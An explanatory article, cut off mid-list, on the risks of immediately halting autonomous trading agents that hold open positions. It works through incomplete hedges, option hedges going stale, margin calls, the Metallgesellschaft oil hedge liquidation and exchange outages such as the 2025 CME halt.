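# Immediate and orderly halts for autonomous trading agents with open positions

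## What a trading agent holds when it is stopped

An automated trading agent is a program that chooses trades and sends orders to a market, often without a person approving each one. Some agents follow fixed rules, and others run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People stop agents for reasons such as a software fault or a run of losses, and the stop may come when a plan is half done. The account is then left with the positions created by the agent's trades up to that moment. Designers of trading systems therefore distinguish an immediate halt, after which the agent may take no further trading action whatever it holds, from an orderly halt, which allows a fixed list of risk-reducing steps before trading ends.

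In a hypothetical example, an agent trades the shares of two banks, Northern and Southern, whose prices usually move together. Both trade at about $50. The agent's model rates Northern as underpriced relative to Southern, so the agent plans to buy 1,000 shares of Northern and sell 1,000 of Southern. If bank shares fall as a group, the loss on Northern should roughly cancel the gain on Southern, so the account should make or lose money only when the gap between the two prices changes. At 10:14 the agent has bought all 1,000 Northern shares but has sold only 400 of Southern, and an order to sell the other 600 is waiting at the exchange. The operator notices something odd in the log and switches the agent off.

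The account now has a $50,000 bet that Northern will rise and a $20,000 bet that Southern will fall. Together they leave a net bet of $30,000 that bank shares will rise, which nobody decided to make.

### Orders and positions

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually with a limit on the price. A venue (an exchange or other platform) matches it against someone else's order, and each match is a fill. Orders often fill in pieces, which is why the agent had sold only 400 of the 1,000 Southern shares. The order for the remaining 600 is a resting order, meaning the venue has received it but has neither filled nor cancelled it.

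Fills create positions. An account that owns shares is long and gains when the price rises. To go short, a trader borrows shares and sells them, and must later buy them back to return them, so a short position gains when the price falls. Either kind is an open position as long as its value moves with the market. The Southern sale was meant as a hedge, a position that offsets the price risk of another. Traders call each of the two trades a leg. The residual exposure, here the $30,000, is the market risk that remains after counting the hedges actually in place.

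Switching off a program affects its orders and positions differently. Cancelling a resting order removes a trade that might have happened later, though the venue may fill the order before the cancellation arrives. A position remains, and it keeps gaining or losing value until someone closes it with a new order, by selling what the account owns or buying back what it owes. In the bank trade, cancelling the resting order would leave the imbalance in place, because those 600 shares were the missing part of the hedge.

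The commands that Robinhood, a large American retail broker, opened to AI agents in 2026 have the same asymmetry. The mid-2026 list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes a command to cancel an open order and another to display the account's positions, but none to close a position. To close one, the agent has to place an ordinary new order.

Disabling an agent does not always cancel its resting orders either. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees testing the company's own agent before its release, pausing or disabling the agent blocks new instructions but does not cancel or unwind any order that Robinhood has already received. Under such terms, the bank trade's order for 600 shares would stay live after the agent was disabled. It might fill an hour later and complete the hedge by luck, fill in part, or never fill. Professional systems more often have a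 kill switch that cancels resting orders as well as blocking new ones, but it too normally does not close positions.

### Four states that make a stop awkward

Many stops do little or no harm, such as when an agent holds only cash or shares that its owner means to keep for years. Stopping an agent causes problems when its account depends on trades that have not happened yet. This commonly occurs in four ways.

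The bank trade is an incomplete hedge. Some gap between the legs is hard to avoid, because they often trade on different venues and one may be easier to buy or sell than the other. Some venues and brokers accept multi-leg orders, which fill all the legs in the right proportions or not at all. Agents connected to Robinhood cannot place multi-leg options orders, according to a guide by the consumer finance site Finder. To combine two options, an agent there has to send one order after the other, and it may be stopped between them.

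A book, the set of positions that a trader manages together, may need continual rebalancing. This is harder to spot, since the book may be perfectly hedged when the stop arrives. Market makers run books of this kind. These firms continually offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the difference between the two prices. Each customer trade changes what they hold, so they keep adjusting their quotes and hedges to bring the book back towards balance.

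Options show the problem most clearly, because a position that is hedged when the agent stops can become unhedged as the market moves. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price up to a certain date. Suppose a dealer has sold calls covering 10,000 shares, and a $1 rise in the share price currently adds about 50 cents per share to the value of those calls. The dealer holds 5,000 shares to offset this. If the share price climbs until each further dollar adds 60 cents, the hedge needs 6,000 shares. A running agent would buy the extra 1,000. If the agent has been stopped, the dealer still holds 5,000 and is exposed as if short 1,000 shares. If the price had fallen instead, the dealer would hold too many shares.

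A stopped agent may also hold a partly executed program. A program trade is a planned set of trades, sometimes in hundreds of stocks, that makes sense only as a whole, such as a pension fund's move from one portfolio to another. Retail agents do the same thing on a small scale. A sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* has the agent rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one stock and 80% in another. If a $10,000 account starts with everything in the first stock, the agent must sell $8,000 of it and buy $8,000 of the second. A stop after the sale leaves $8,000 in cash. The owner asked to be fully invested and will miss any rise in the meantime, even though cash may look safe.

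When restarted, an agent that works through a saved list of trades also risks repeating some of them unless it has an exact record of which ones it completed. An agent that calculates its trades from its current holdings can resume without that record.

Finally, a stopped agent may have duties with a deadline. An account that trades on borrowed money must keep a minimum of its own capital, and when losses push it below that minimum, the broker issues a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities. If nobody meets the call, the broker can sell whichever of the account's holdings it chooses. Options expire on a set date, and those worth exercising may turn into share positions overnight. Some futures contracts (agreements to trade at a fixed price on a later date) oblige anyone still holding them at the end to deliver the goods or take delivery. Halting the agent doesn't change these deadlines,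 so someone must know that they are now responsible for tasks the agent would have done, such as closing a futures contract or rolling it over.

An account can be in several of these states at once. An options market maker stopped on the morning of an expiry may have positions with missing legs, a drifting hedge and a deadline that afternoon.

### Who can order a halt

The agent may stop itself, for instance when losses pass a limit in its code. Its operator, the person or firm running it, can switch it off. When Robinhood launched its service in May, it said customers could disconnect an agent with one tap in the app (Robinhood, 2026). The broker that passes the orders to market can refuse to take any more. A clearing firm usually guarantees that the trades will settle, so it bears the loss if a trader cannot pay. It can withdraw the credit that the trading depends on. A trading venue can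 cut off a single participant or suspend a whole product. A public authority can also intervene, as when a securities regulator suspends trading in a company's shares or a court freezes an account.

What can still be traded after a halt depends on whether the operator, the exchange or the clearing firm stopped the agent. An operator who switches off an agent can normally still log in and sell the last 600 Southern shares by hand. If the exchange has suspended Southern, nobody can sell it there, and any hedge has to use another venue or another instrument. Once a clearing firm has withdrawn its credit, the trader may be able to make only the trades that the firm approves.

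Parties further from the strategy also know less about it. The operator knows that the Southern sale and the Northern purchase are two legs of one trade. If the legs are held at different brokers, each broker sees what looks like a single unhedged position, and a broker worried about risk might reasonably close it. That would leave the other leg without a hedge.

Retail customers have the authority to halt a trading agent but may not have time to do so. Robinhood warns in its overview that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time." In the version that employees tested, automations could run as often as once a minute and place trades each time, without confirmation if the user had turned approvals off.

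Finder's review of five platforms' terms describes a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee had built and given $50,000. On February 22, days after it was built, the bot was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it held, worth about a quarter of a million dollars according to the bot. This was a payment rather than a trade, and the bot had no link to a brokerage account, but the transfer happened too fast for a halt to prevent it, and a halt could not have reversed it.

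The same review found that all five platforms (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. A customer who disconnects the agent is therefore responsible for any positions it leaves open.

### Trading agents in use in 2026

Most automated trading systems at professional firms are rule-based. One program quotes prices as a market maker, another splits a large order into small pieces over the day, and a third looks for the same asset at two prices. These systems can be very complicated, but engineers can in principle list the states they may be in when they stop. Institutional investors have long used such automation and have more recently invested in AI agents, as Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* notes. Trading firms guard the details of their systems, so it is difficult to say how far they have gone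 with AI agents.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to the end of September, describes four components of a language-model trading agent: perception, which takes in prices, news and charts; memory; reasoning, which produces a decision; and execution, which turns the decision into orders. The agent's plan may exist only as text that the model has written for itself, so an operator who stops the agent mid-trade may have to read that text to learn what the open position was for.

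The research is of limited help on this point. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 tested a system whose trading actions fed into a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of those 80 reported their execution semantics, the rules by which orders turn into trades. When a study doesn't report these rules, readers can't tell whether its test allowed for the kind of partial fills that left the bank trade lopsided.

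Most public numbers come from retail trading, especially from Robinhood. In May 2026 the company let customers connect outside agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models operate other software. In September it announced agents inside its own app. By then customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, according to Robinhood (2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) presents the 30 million as transactions, but a tool use can be just a price lookup.

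Finder reports a later count from Robinhood of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. On an October 27 earnings call, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said these accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Growth has been quick, but the typical agent account is still small, with an average of roughly $1,250 per customer. Together, the accounts hold less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform.

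Webull, Public, SoFi and Coinbase also brought trading agents to retail customers this year, and eToro lets its users connect their own. Webull's disclosures describe no separate account for the agent, which connects to the customer's main account. After a stop, the agent's unfinished trades may be mixed in with shares the customer bought by hand, and someone has to work out which are which.

The crypto exchanges OKX, Bybit and Kraken and the prediction market Polymarket have also opened interfaces for agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, which calls adoption "still nascent." Some traders in that article build their own agents with open-source tools. Their only off switch may be closing a program on a laptop, which does not by itself cancel open orders at the exchange.

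FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA's concerns include agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended.

The positions a retail agent can leave open when it is stopped have changed within the year. At launch, Robinhood's agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, so a stop could normally do no worse than leave a rebalancing half finished. They can now also trade crypto and options, and options bring expiry dates and hedges that drift. The terms for employee testers also provided for margin accounts, in which a customer can lose more than the original deposit. Robinhood still doesn't let agents trade futures, but Webull already does.

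## How a halt can cause a loss

A halt-caused loss is how much worse an account's result is after a halt than it would have been if the same system had kept running. If the account ends the day down $50,000 but would have ended down $10,000 without the halt, the halt-caused loss is $40,000. If the account would have lost more without the halt, the figure is negative and the halt saved money.

### The baseline

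A halt causes a loss if the account ends up worse off than it would have if the agent had kept running. Both cases start from the positions held at the moment of the halt and use the same market prices up to the same later time, usually when someone closes the positions or restarts the agent. Anything people do by hand in the meantime counts toward the result after the halt, so an operator who acts quickly can reduce the loss.

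The baseline uses the agent as it was, including its faults. Operators usually stop an agent because something looks wrong, and comparing the halt with a repaired agent they didn't have would make almost any halt look expensive.

The loss from the original fault is separate from any loss the halt causes, because it happened before the halt. If a bug made the agent overpay for shares by $30,000 before anyone switched it off, the halt did not cause that loss.

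A halt can also reveal an earlier loss. An operator who checks the account after stopping the agent may find a holding still recorded at last week's price, although its value has since fallen by $50,000. The account would have had the same loss if the agent had kept running, but no one would have noticed. To keep such losses out of a comparison between halting the agent and letting it run, the operator has to value every position at its current market price in both cases.

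Nobody can observe the baseline, since the agent didn't keep running. For a rule-based agent, engineers can estimate it by running a copy of the program on the recorded prices, as long as the agent's own trades were too small to move those prices much. A language model may trade differently each time it is given the same prices, so several replays would give a range of results.

### A hedge stopped partway

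Suppose an agent plans to hold $10 million of stock A against a $10 million short position in stock B. Each stock has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price change) of 2%. Their correlation is 0.98, where 1 would mean they always move together.

With a long position of *a* dollars and a short position of *b* dollars, the standard deviation of the account's daily profit or loss is

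σ√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

where σ is the volatility and ρ the correlation. The first two terms under the root are the risks of the two legs taken alone, and the third subtracts the part that cancels out. *The Hedging Efficiency of Crude Oil Markets*, a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, gives a more general version for oil and oil futures, in which the two volatilities can differ.

In millions of dollars, the root for the complete hedge is √(100 + 100 − 196) = 2, so the standard deviation is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000. If the agent stops after selling only 40% of the planned short, *b* is 4 and the root is √(100 + 16 − 78.4), or about 6.13, so the standard deviation is about $123,000. With no short position, it is $200,000.

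| Short position in B when the agent stops | Daily standard deviation | Chance of losing more than $100,000 in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (complete) | $40,000 | 0.6% |
| $4 million (40% filled) | $123,000 | 21% |
| None | $200,000 | 31% |

The last column assumes that profits and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Real prices have more extreme days than that, so 0.6% is probably too low.

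Suppose that A falls by 3% the next day and B by 2.8%. With the complete hedge, the account loses $300,000 on A and makes $280,000 on B, a net loss of $20,000. With the short only 40% filled, it makes $112,000 on B and loses $188,000 overall. If the running agent would have sold the remaining $6 million of B right after the moment of the halt, the halt-caused loss is $168,000, which is the missing $6 million multiplied by B's 2.8% fall. Stock A doesn't affect this figure because the account holds the same amount of it in both cases.

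The operator may see a much larger loss than the halt caused. If the agent had also overpaid by $30,000 before the halt, and the $50,000 fall in an older holding came to light afterwards, the account would show a total loss of $268,000, of which the halt caused $168,000.

The halt can also be the less risky choice. Suppose a bug would have led the agent to short $30 million of B instead of $10 million. Without the halt, it would have had a daily standard deviation of about $406,000. Freezing the account with the short 40% filled would have avoided more than two thirds of that risk.

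Finishing the hedge reduces risk only if the two stocks move together closely enough. If their correlation dropped to 0.7, the complete hedge and the 40% hedge would be equally risky, each with a daily standard deviation of about $155,000. Below 0.7, selling the rest of B would add risk. Correlations can change quickly in a disturbed market, which is also when operators are likely to stop agents. A plan to finish the hedge after a halt therefore depends on a correlation estimate that may be out of date.

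### Option hedges that go stale

The options dealer from the previous section had sold calls covering 10,000 shares and held 5,000 shares as a hedge. Suppose the agent stops when the shares are at $50. At that price, a $1 rise adds 50 cents per share to the value of the calls. At $52 the next dollar adds 60 cents, at $54 it adds 70 cents, and so on. A running agent would adjust the hedge after every $2 move. It would buy 1,000 shares at $52 and another 1,000 at $54, and sell them if the price came back down.

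If the price climbs from $50 to $54, the dealer loses $24,000 on the calls it sold and gains $20,000 on the stopped account's 5,000 shares, for a net loss of $4,000. The running agent would have raised the holding to 6,000 shares halfway through the climb and lost $2,000. At $58 the stopped account is down $16,000 and the running agent $4,000. The running agent loses another $1,000 with each further $2 rise, while the stopped account's loss grows with the square of the move, so it is small when the price barely changes.

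If the price rises to $52 and falls back to $50, the stopped account does better than the running agent. Its 5,000 shares are again the right number, and it has lost nothing. The running agent bought 1,000 shares at $52 and sold them at $50, losing $2,000. Dealers who sell options treat such losses as a normal cost of hedging and charge buyers enough to cover them on average. By not adjusting the hedge, the stopped account avoids these small, frequent costs but risks a rare, large loss.

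### Half-finished programs and missed deadlines

Suppose a pension fund with $100 million is moving $40 million from bonds into shares, and the agent stops after selling the bonds but before buying the shares. If shares rise by 1.5% the next day, the fund misses a gain of $600,000. Its account shows no loss, so a list of losing positions would not show the missed gain. Holding the cash makes the account less volatile, but it adds risk from the trustees' point of view because the fund's return can now differ from that of the portfolio they chose.

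The order of the trades matters. An agent that buys the shares first and stops before selling the bonds leaves the fund with $140 million of investments and a $40 million debt. The fund then loses more if markets fall and may face a margin call.

A margin call is more costly when nobody answers it. Suppose an account holds $100,000 of shares, bought partly with a $60,000 loan, and the broker requires the owner's capital to be at least 30% of the shares' value. The shares fall to $84,000, which leaves the owner with $24,000 of capital, or just under 29%. A running agent would sell $4,000 of shares and repay part of the loan, bringing the owner's capital back to 30%. If the agent has stopped and its owner is asleep, the broker may sell all $84,000. If shares sell at 3% below the market price, the broker's sale costs the owner $2,520, while the agent's would have cost $120. The owner would also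 miss any later recovery in the price.

An account can miss a payment even when its hedge works as intended. GlobalCapital's *Hedging with Futures, Price Volatility and Fund Risk* explains that most futures contracts settle every day, when the side that lost money that day pays the side that made it. A trader who has bought gas for delivery in January and sold futures against it must pay whenever gas prices rise, although the matching gain on the gas may not arrive until January. If the agent that made these payments has been halted, the broker may close the futures for non-payment and leave the gas unhedged.

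A halt can cause a similar loss when options expire. Suppose an agent holds calls that give it the right to buy 1,000 shares at $50, and the shares stand at $53 on the afternoon the calls expire. Selling the calls before the close would bring in about $3,000. The halted agent doesn't sell them, so the broker exercises them automatically and the account pays $50,000 for the shares. The shares open at $48 on Monday, which is a loss of $2,000. Adding the $3,000 from the missed sale, the halt has caused a loss of about $5,000. The account could also lose more if the shares keep falling, whereas before expiry it could lose no more than the value of the calls. Where exercise isn't automatic and nobody gives the instruction, the calls lapse and the account loses the $3,000.

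### "A stopped system does no more harm"

One argument for always halting at once is that a stopped system does no more harm. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An agent affects an account only through its trades.
2. A halted agent makes no more trades.
3. A trade has had its full effect on the account once it has filled.
4. Therefore a halted agent can do the account no more harm.

Premise 1 is true of an agent that can only trade. Premise 2 is true if the halt also cancels resting orders, which some off switches don't do. Premise 3 is false because a position keeps gaining or losing value after the trade is filled. The risk it adds also depends on later trades. Buying $10 million of A was sensible as part of a plan that included selling B, but without that sale it became a large bet on A.

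Premise 3 does hold for some actions. The bot that gave away its whole balance in February had done all its damage by the time the transfer went through. The premise also holds for an agent that has sold everything for cash and has nothing left to buy. People who find the argument convincing may be thinking of cases like these, or of machines such as a factory press, which stays as it is after someone cuts the power.

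The halt causes the later loss, even though the loss also depends on the market's price move. If the agent had kept running, it would have had a complete hedge when the price moved, and the halt is the only difference between the two cases.

A stopped agent makes no new mistakes, which is a good reason to halt one that has begun to send wrong orders. The benefit of halting depends on how likely the agent was to make more mistakes and how much they would have cost, and it has to be weighed against the risk in the positions the agent leaves open.

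### Higher risk and higher expected loss

If A and B had risen by 3% and 2.8% instead of falling, the account would have made $188,000 with the unfinished hedge and $20,000 with the complete hedge, so the halt would have increased the profit by $168,000. An incomplete hedge makes both large losses and large gains more likely. If B is as likely to rise as to fall, the average loss caused by the halt in this example is zero.

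The expected loss from the halt may even be slightly negative. Shares tend to rise over the long run, and the halt leaves the account short $6 million less of B than planned. At an average rise of 0.03% a day, this benefits the account by $1,800 a day. The halt also saves the cost of selling the rest of B. But the account gives up the profit the agent expected from the gap between the two prices, which was the reason for the trade.

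Higher risk can matter even when the average loss is zero, because accounts have limited capital. If losses grow too large, the broker closes the positions, and the trader can't benefit from a later recovery. Suppose the broker does this after a loss of $150,000. Under the same normal distribution, a one-day loss of that size happens less than once in 10,000 days with the complete hedge, but about one day in nine with 40% of the short filled.

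The risk also increases over time. If daily price changes are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so with the 40% hedge it reaches about $245,000 after four days.

Some consequences of a halt raise the expected loss. An option that lapses while it still has value, a late-payment fee, and the discount a broker accepts in a forced sale are losses in every case. Trading out of a position quickly usually costs more than doing it slowly. An operator who wants to know whether halts are expensive should therefore separate these costs from gains and losses that depended on which way the market moved. The operator can learn little about the second kind from a single bad outcome, and traders left with half a hedge by exchange outages have sometimes made money from it.

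### The liquidation of Metallgesellschaft's oil hedges

Economists have long disagreed about whether the German industrial group Metallgesellschaft lost most of its money by trading oil or by stopping. People made every decision, but the economists disagree about what would have happened if the program had kept running, and the same comparison is needed to judge whether halting an autonomous agent caused a loss.

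*Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995) gives the history. From 1992 the group's American oil subsidiary sold petrol, diesel and heating oil at prices fixed for up to ten years. By September 1993 it had promised to deliver more than 150 million barrels. A rise in oil prices would have forced it to supply fuel below the market price, so it hedged by buying futures and similar contracts that gain value when oil prices rise. Futures reaching many years ahead didn't exist, and private contracts of that length would have taken most of the profit, so the subsidiary bought contracts close to expiry, one barrel for each barrel promised, and replaced them as they expired.

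Oil prices then fell. The program had grown to roughly 160 million barrels by December, and at that size each $1 fall in the price of a barrel means a $160 million loss on the hedge, payable within days or months. The matching gain on the customer contracts would arrive over ten years. Replacing the expiring contracts also became costly, because the plan relied on later-dated futures being cheaper than those about to expire, and for most of 1993 they were more expensive. At a difference of 10 cents a barrel, replacing the whole hedge once costs $16 million.

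*The Management of Financial Risks at German Nonfinancial Firms* (Frankel and Palmer, 1996) reports that the American business needed more than $1 billion of funding in the last quarter of 1993, and that over $800 million of it came through the parent company. In December the group's supervisory board dismissed the chief executive. The new managers sold off the hedge and began cancelling the customer contracts. Auditors later put the loss at $1.3 billion.

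The economists Christopher Culp and Merton Miller blamed the liquidation. They argued, as Kuprianov explains at length, that the auditors had undervalued the customer contracts. Those contracts had become more valuable as oil prices fell, because the customers were committed to paying more than the market price. Counting that gain, Culp and Miller calculated a net loss of $170 million. The new managers had apparently cancelled the contracts without asking the customers for any payment. On these figures, the company gave away about $1.1 billion, and the halt caused nearly all of the reported loss. *View from Frankfurt* (Eisenhammer, 1994) quotes Miller, a Nobel laureate, as saying that the traders "had the correct understanding, until the new management came along".

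The critics blamed the hedge. Prices of short-dated oil contracts swing much more than prices for delivery years ahead, and Kuprianov reports an estimate by Franklin Edwards and Michael Canter that the correlation between the two was only about 50%. In the formula for stocks A and B, a correlation of 0.5 means that a full-sized hedge leaves as much risk as no hedge. Edwards and Canter calculated that futures on 61 million barrels would have kept the subsidiary's cash flows steadiest, although it had committed to deliver 160 million. Antonio Mello and John Parsons went further and called the program a speculation on the pattern of futures prices, with the customer contracts as a partial hedge. They defended the decision to end it as the only way to limit even larger losses. *Reexamining Metallgesellschaft's Hedging Policy* (Haddock, 2020) reports that Craig Pirrong's 1997 study found the company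 had at times taken on between 19% and 350% more risk than it needed to.

Both sides can be partly right, because a badly designed hedge and a badly executed liquidation are separate causes of loss. The size of the hedge explains why the subsidiary ran short of cash in 1993, but not why the managers cancelled valuable contracts for nothing. Even Edwards and Canter, who thought the hedge too large, were puzzled by the cancellations. If Culp and Miller valued the contracts correctly, the cancellations are the clearest example in this case of a loss caused by a halt. The valuation is uncertain, though, because the contracts ran for up to ten years and some customers might have gone bankrupt before they ended.

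Part of the reported loss had also built up before the halt. In September 1993, the auditor reported a profit for the American subsidiary and a massive loss for the German parent because the two countries had different accounting rules, according to PE Media Network's *Oil trading's biggest bust*. The discrepancy alarmed creditors and made it harder to borrow. Selling the futures made the paper loss final but did not cause their fall in value.

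Oil prices began to rise in 1994, soon after the sale, and Kuprianov notes that the subsidiary could apparently have recovered most or all of its losses by keeping its position. This is weaker evidence against the liquidation than it seems, because higher prices would have produced gains on the futures but also made the fixed-price contracts less valuable. If the hedge matched the contracts as well as its defenders believed, the two effects would largely have cancelled out. If the hedge was too large, the extra gain would have been luck, which a frozen position can also bring.

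A simulation suits the question better because it covers many possible price paths. Nicolas Bollen and Robert Whaley published one in 1998, which Haddock summarises. They simulated 5,000 ten-year oil price paths and calculated what the program would have earned on each if the company had kept it. The program made a profit on 99.9% of them, averaging $4 billion when the hedge covered every barrel. But on a third of the paths, the company would at some point have been at least $1 billion short of cash.

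The 99.9% figure depends heavily on the model's data, which came from 1985 to 1991, before the unusual prices of 1993. Edwards and Canter pointed out that the soybean and copper futures markets went through a lasting change around 1975, after a decade in which a strategy like the subsidiary's would have made money. Haddock's own figures also show that the favourable pattern was never dependable. Between January 1988 and November 1991, later-dated futures were cheaper in 65% of months for petrol but only 41% for heating oil.

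A harder problem for the baseline is that a program left running earns its eventual profit only if someone covers its cash shortfalls until then. Mello and Parsons thought the banks had good reason to refuse, since the parent had run up a cash deficit of 5.65 billion marks between 1988 and 1993. The New York Mercantile Exchange had raised the subsidiary's margin requirements, and some trading partners were ending their contracts. If the money would have run out in January, the alternative to the liquidation was a forced sale by others, and the halt caused a much smaller loss than Culp and Miller believed.

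Culp and Miller answered that Deutsche Bank, a large shareholder as well as a lender, should have been willing to keep the hedge going. The bank could clearly find money in an emergency, since Frankel and Palmer report that it and Dresdner Bank had advanced $900 million by the end of December. Frankel and Palmer also found that the supervisory board, which a Deutsche Bank executive chaired, had received only a general outline of the strategy. Like a broker who sees only one leg of a trade, the board could stop the program without knowing much about what each part was for.

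The subsidiary's managers had suggested that the company instead buy options to protect itself against a rise in oil prices while it looked for long-term funding or a buyer for the whole program. Culp and Miller supported this plan. The company would have had to pay for the options at the start, but it would not have faced margin calls on them and could have kept the customer contracts until someone paid a fair price for them.

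## Venue outages and halts that left traders with open positions

The cost of stopping Metallgesellschaft's oil program is hard to estimate, partly because the program itself may have been badly designed. Venue outages avoid this problem. Many of the traders they cut off have working systems and sensible positions, so their own mistakes don't explain their losses.

The baseline is harder to estimate when an exchange stops all trading, because there are no recorded prices on which to replay an agent's trades. Anyone estimating it has to guess the prices for the missing hours, and the guess is least reliable when the exchange stopped because prices were already moving violently.

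### The CME outage of November 2025

The halt least connected to market prices began on the evening of Thanksgiving, November 27, 2025, when a cooling failure overheated the data centre near Chicago from which CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, CME emailed clients that it had halted its futures and options markets, as Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report. Stock futures reopened almost 11 hours later, at 8:30 the next morning, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*.

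CME's electronic markets for government bonds and currencies, BrokerTec and EBS, reopened while futures and options were still down, according to The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted*. For part of the outage, traders could therefore buy and sell Treasury bonds on BrokerTec but not the CME futures that dealers commonly use to hedge them.

A dealer who owned bonds and had already sold futures against them was still hedged. One who had not yet sold the futures was exposed, but could sell the bonds once BrokerTec reopened. Someone who wanted to get out of S&P 500 futures had fewer choices, because the US stock market was closed for the night. Substitutes also became scarcer. Karoliina Liimatainen's *What the CME Outage Teaches Us About Modern Markets* (2025) describes how some brokers withdrew products or priced them from internal estimates.

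A trader with a clear plan can estimate the loss from a halt fairly well. Suppose an agent was about to sell $6 million of stock futures when the market stopped, and sold them as soon as it reopened. If the price was 0.5% lower by then, the outage cost $30,000. This assumes the futures would have reached about the same price by morning if CME had stayed open, which is reasonable here because the outage was caused by a broken cooling system, which is unrelated to share prices.

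There is no official total of losses across all traders. The outage also happened on a holiday night, when most of Wall Street was shut, so it is weak evidence of what a similar failure would cost on a busy day.

The data centre's operator first told clients, including CME, about cooling problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). That was more than 16 hours before trading stopped. If traders had known, they could have completed or reduced their hedges before the evening.

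### US stocks and funds on August 24, 2015

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) hold baskets of assets, and their own shares trade like stocks. Market makers keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket. When the ETF is too cheap, they buy it and short the shares in the basket. On the morning of August 24, 2015, US exchanges repeatedly halted trading in one side of such trades while the other side stayed open.

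The pauses came from a rule that sets a price band around each security's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large stocks and funds, the band was 5% in either direction, or 10% in the first 15 minutes of the day. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the security's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes in that security across the US market. There were 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016).

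The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found that 1,058 of the trading pauses on August 24, 2015 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly ETFs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses, but some had several. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), one ETF had 11 pauses, which add up to at least 55 minutes.

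A market maker who had bought an ETF just before a pause could not sell it during the pause. One who bought an ETF while some of its stocks were paused could not sell those stocks short. Options on an ETF stop trading whenever the ETF does, so an options dealer could trade neither the options nor the ETF normally used to hedge them. Futures or a similar fund might serve as a replacement hedge, but the most widely traded S&P 500 futures had also paused for the five minutes before the stock market opened.

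Market makers also had trouble valuing ETFs. Many NYSE stocks opened late, and until they did, the official S&P 500 index used their closing prices from Friday. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff note, puts the index's largest fall at 5.2%. The biggest ETF that tracks the index fell by 7.8%. To an agent comparing the two, the ETF would have looked underpriced, partly because the index included old prices.

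Some market makers held back because they feared that exchanges would cancel trades made at extreme prices. Wilson and colleagues give an example in which a market maker buys 100 shares of an ETF at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange cancels only the purchase after the price has risen to $103, the market maker is short 100 shares and has lost $690. Exchanges cancelled very few trades that day, but market makers could not have known this in advance.

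No official figure separates the losses caused by the pauses from those caused by the falling market. InvestmentNews quotes a financial adviser whose clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. The adviser had placed orders to sell automatically after a 15% fall, and some filled about 30% down. The pauses may have made this worse by scaring off buyers, but a wave of selling into a thin market could have had the same effect on its own.

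Three ETFs that track the S&P 500 allow a rough comparison. SPY and VOO stayed close to the price of S&P 500 futures, though their spreads, the gaps between the best prices to buy and to sell, were about six times as wide as normal. IVV paused twice, and between the pauses its spread rose to more than 250 times the average. All three hold essentially the same stocks, so their holdings don't explain the difference.

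The pauses may still not have caused it, because IVV paused only after its price had reached the edge of its band. The consultants at Cornerstone, who did the analysis for the SEC, called it exploratory and suggested a better test, which is to check how well an ETF's options were trading just before the ETF paused. The pause may have protected investors from bad prices if the options were already trading poorly, and probably did less good if they were trading well.

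Wilson and colleagues think some market makers' systems also shut down that morning because they mistook extreme prices for data errors. The day is therefore weaker evidence about venue halts than the CME outage is.

### The crypto sell-off and automatic deleveraging

On October 10, 2025, a cryptocurrency crash exposed traders to a different kind of halt, in which a venue closes a profitable position without its owner's consent. Much crypto trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Every long has a matching short, so the venue pays the winners with money from the losers. Traders often put up only a small part of a position's value as collateral, and a fast enough fall in price can use up all the collateral.

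Suppose a trader on one venue is long 6,000 coins, bought at $80 with $8 of collateral for each. The collateral runs out if the price falls to $72, known as the bankruptcy price. A fund on the same venue is short 10,000 coins at $100. It also owns 10,000 actual coins, which it bought at $100 and keeps elsewhere, so it is fully hedged. The price then drops suddenly to $70. Details differ between venues, but automatic deleveraging typically works like this:

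1. The venue takes over the losing long and tries to sell it in the market. This is a liquidation.
2. Selling 6,000 coins at $70 would leave the venue $2 short on each, or $12,000 in total. It first tries to cover this from its insurance fund, a reserve kept for such shortfalls.
3. If the insurance fund doesn't have enough money, the venue ranks the traders who are short, usually putting those with the largest profits and the most leverage first.
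4. The venue closes 6,000 coins of the highest-ranked short, in this case the hedged fund's, against the bankrupt long at $72.

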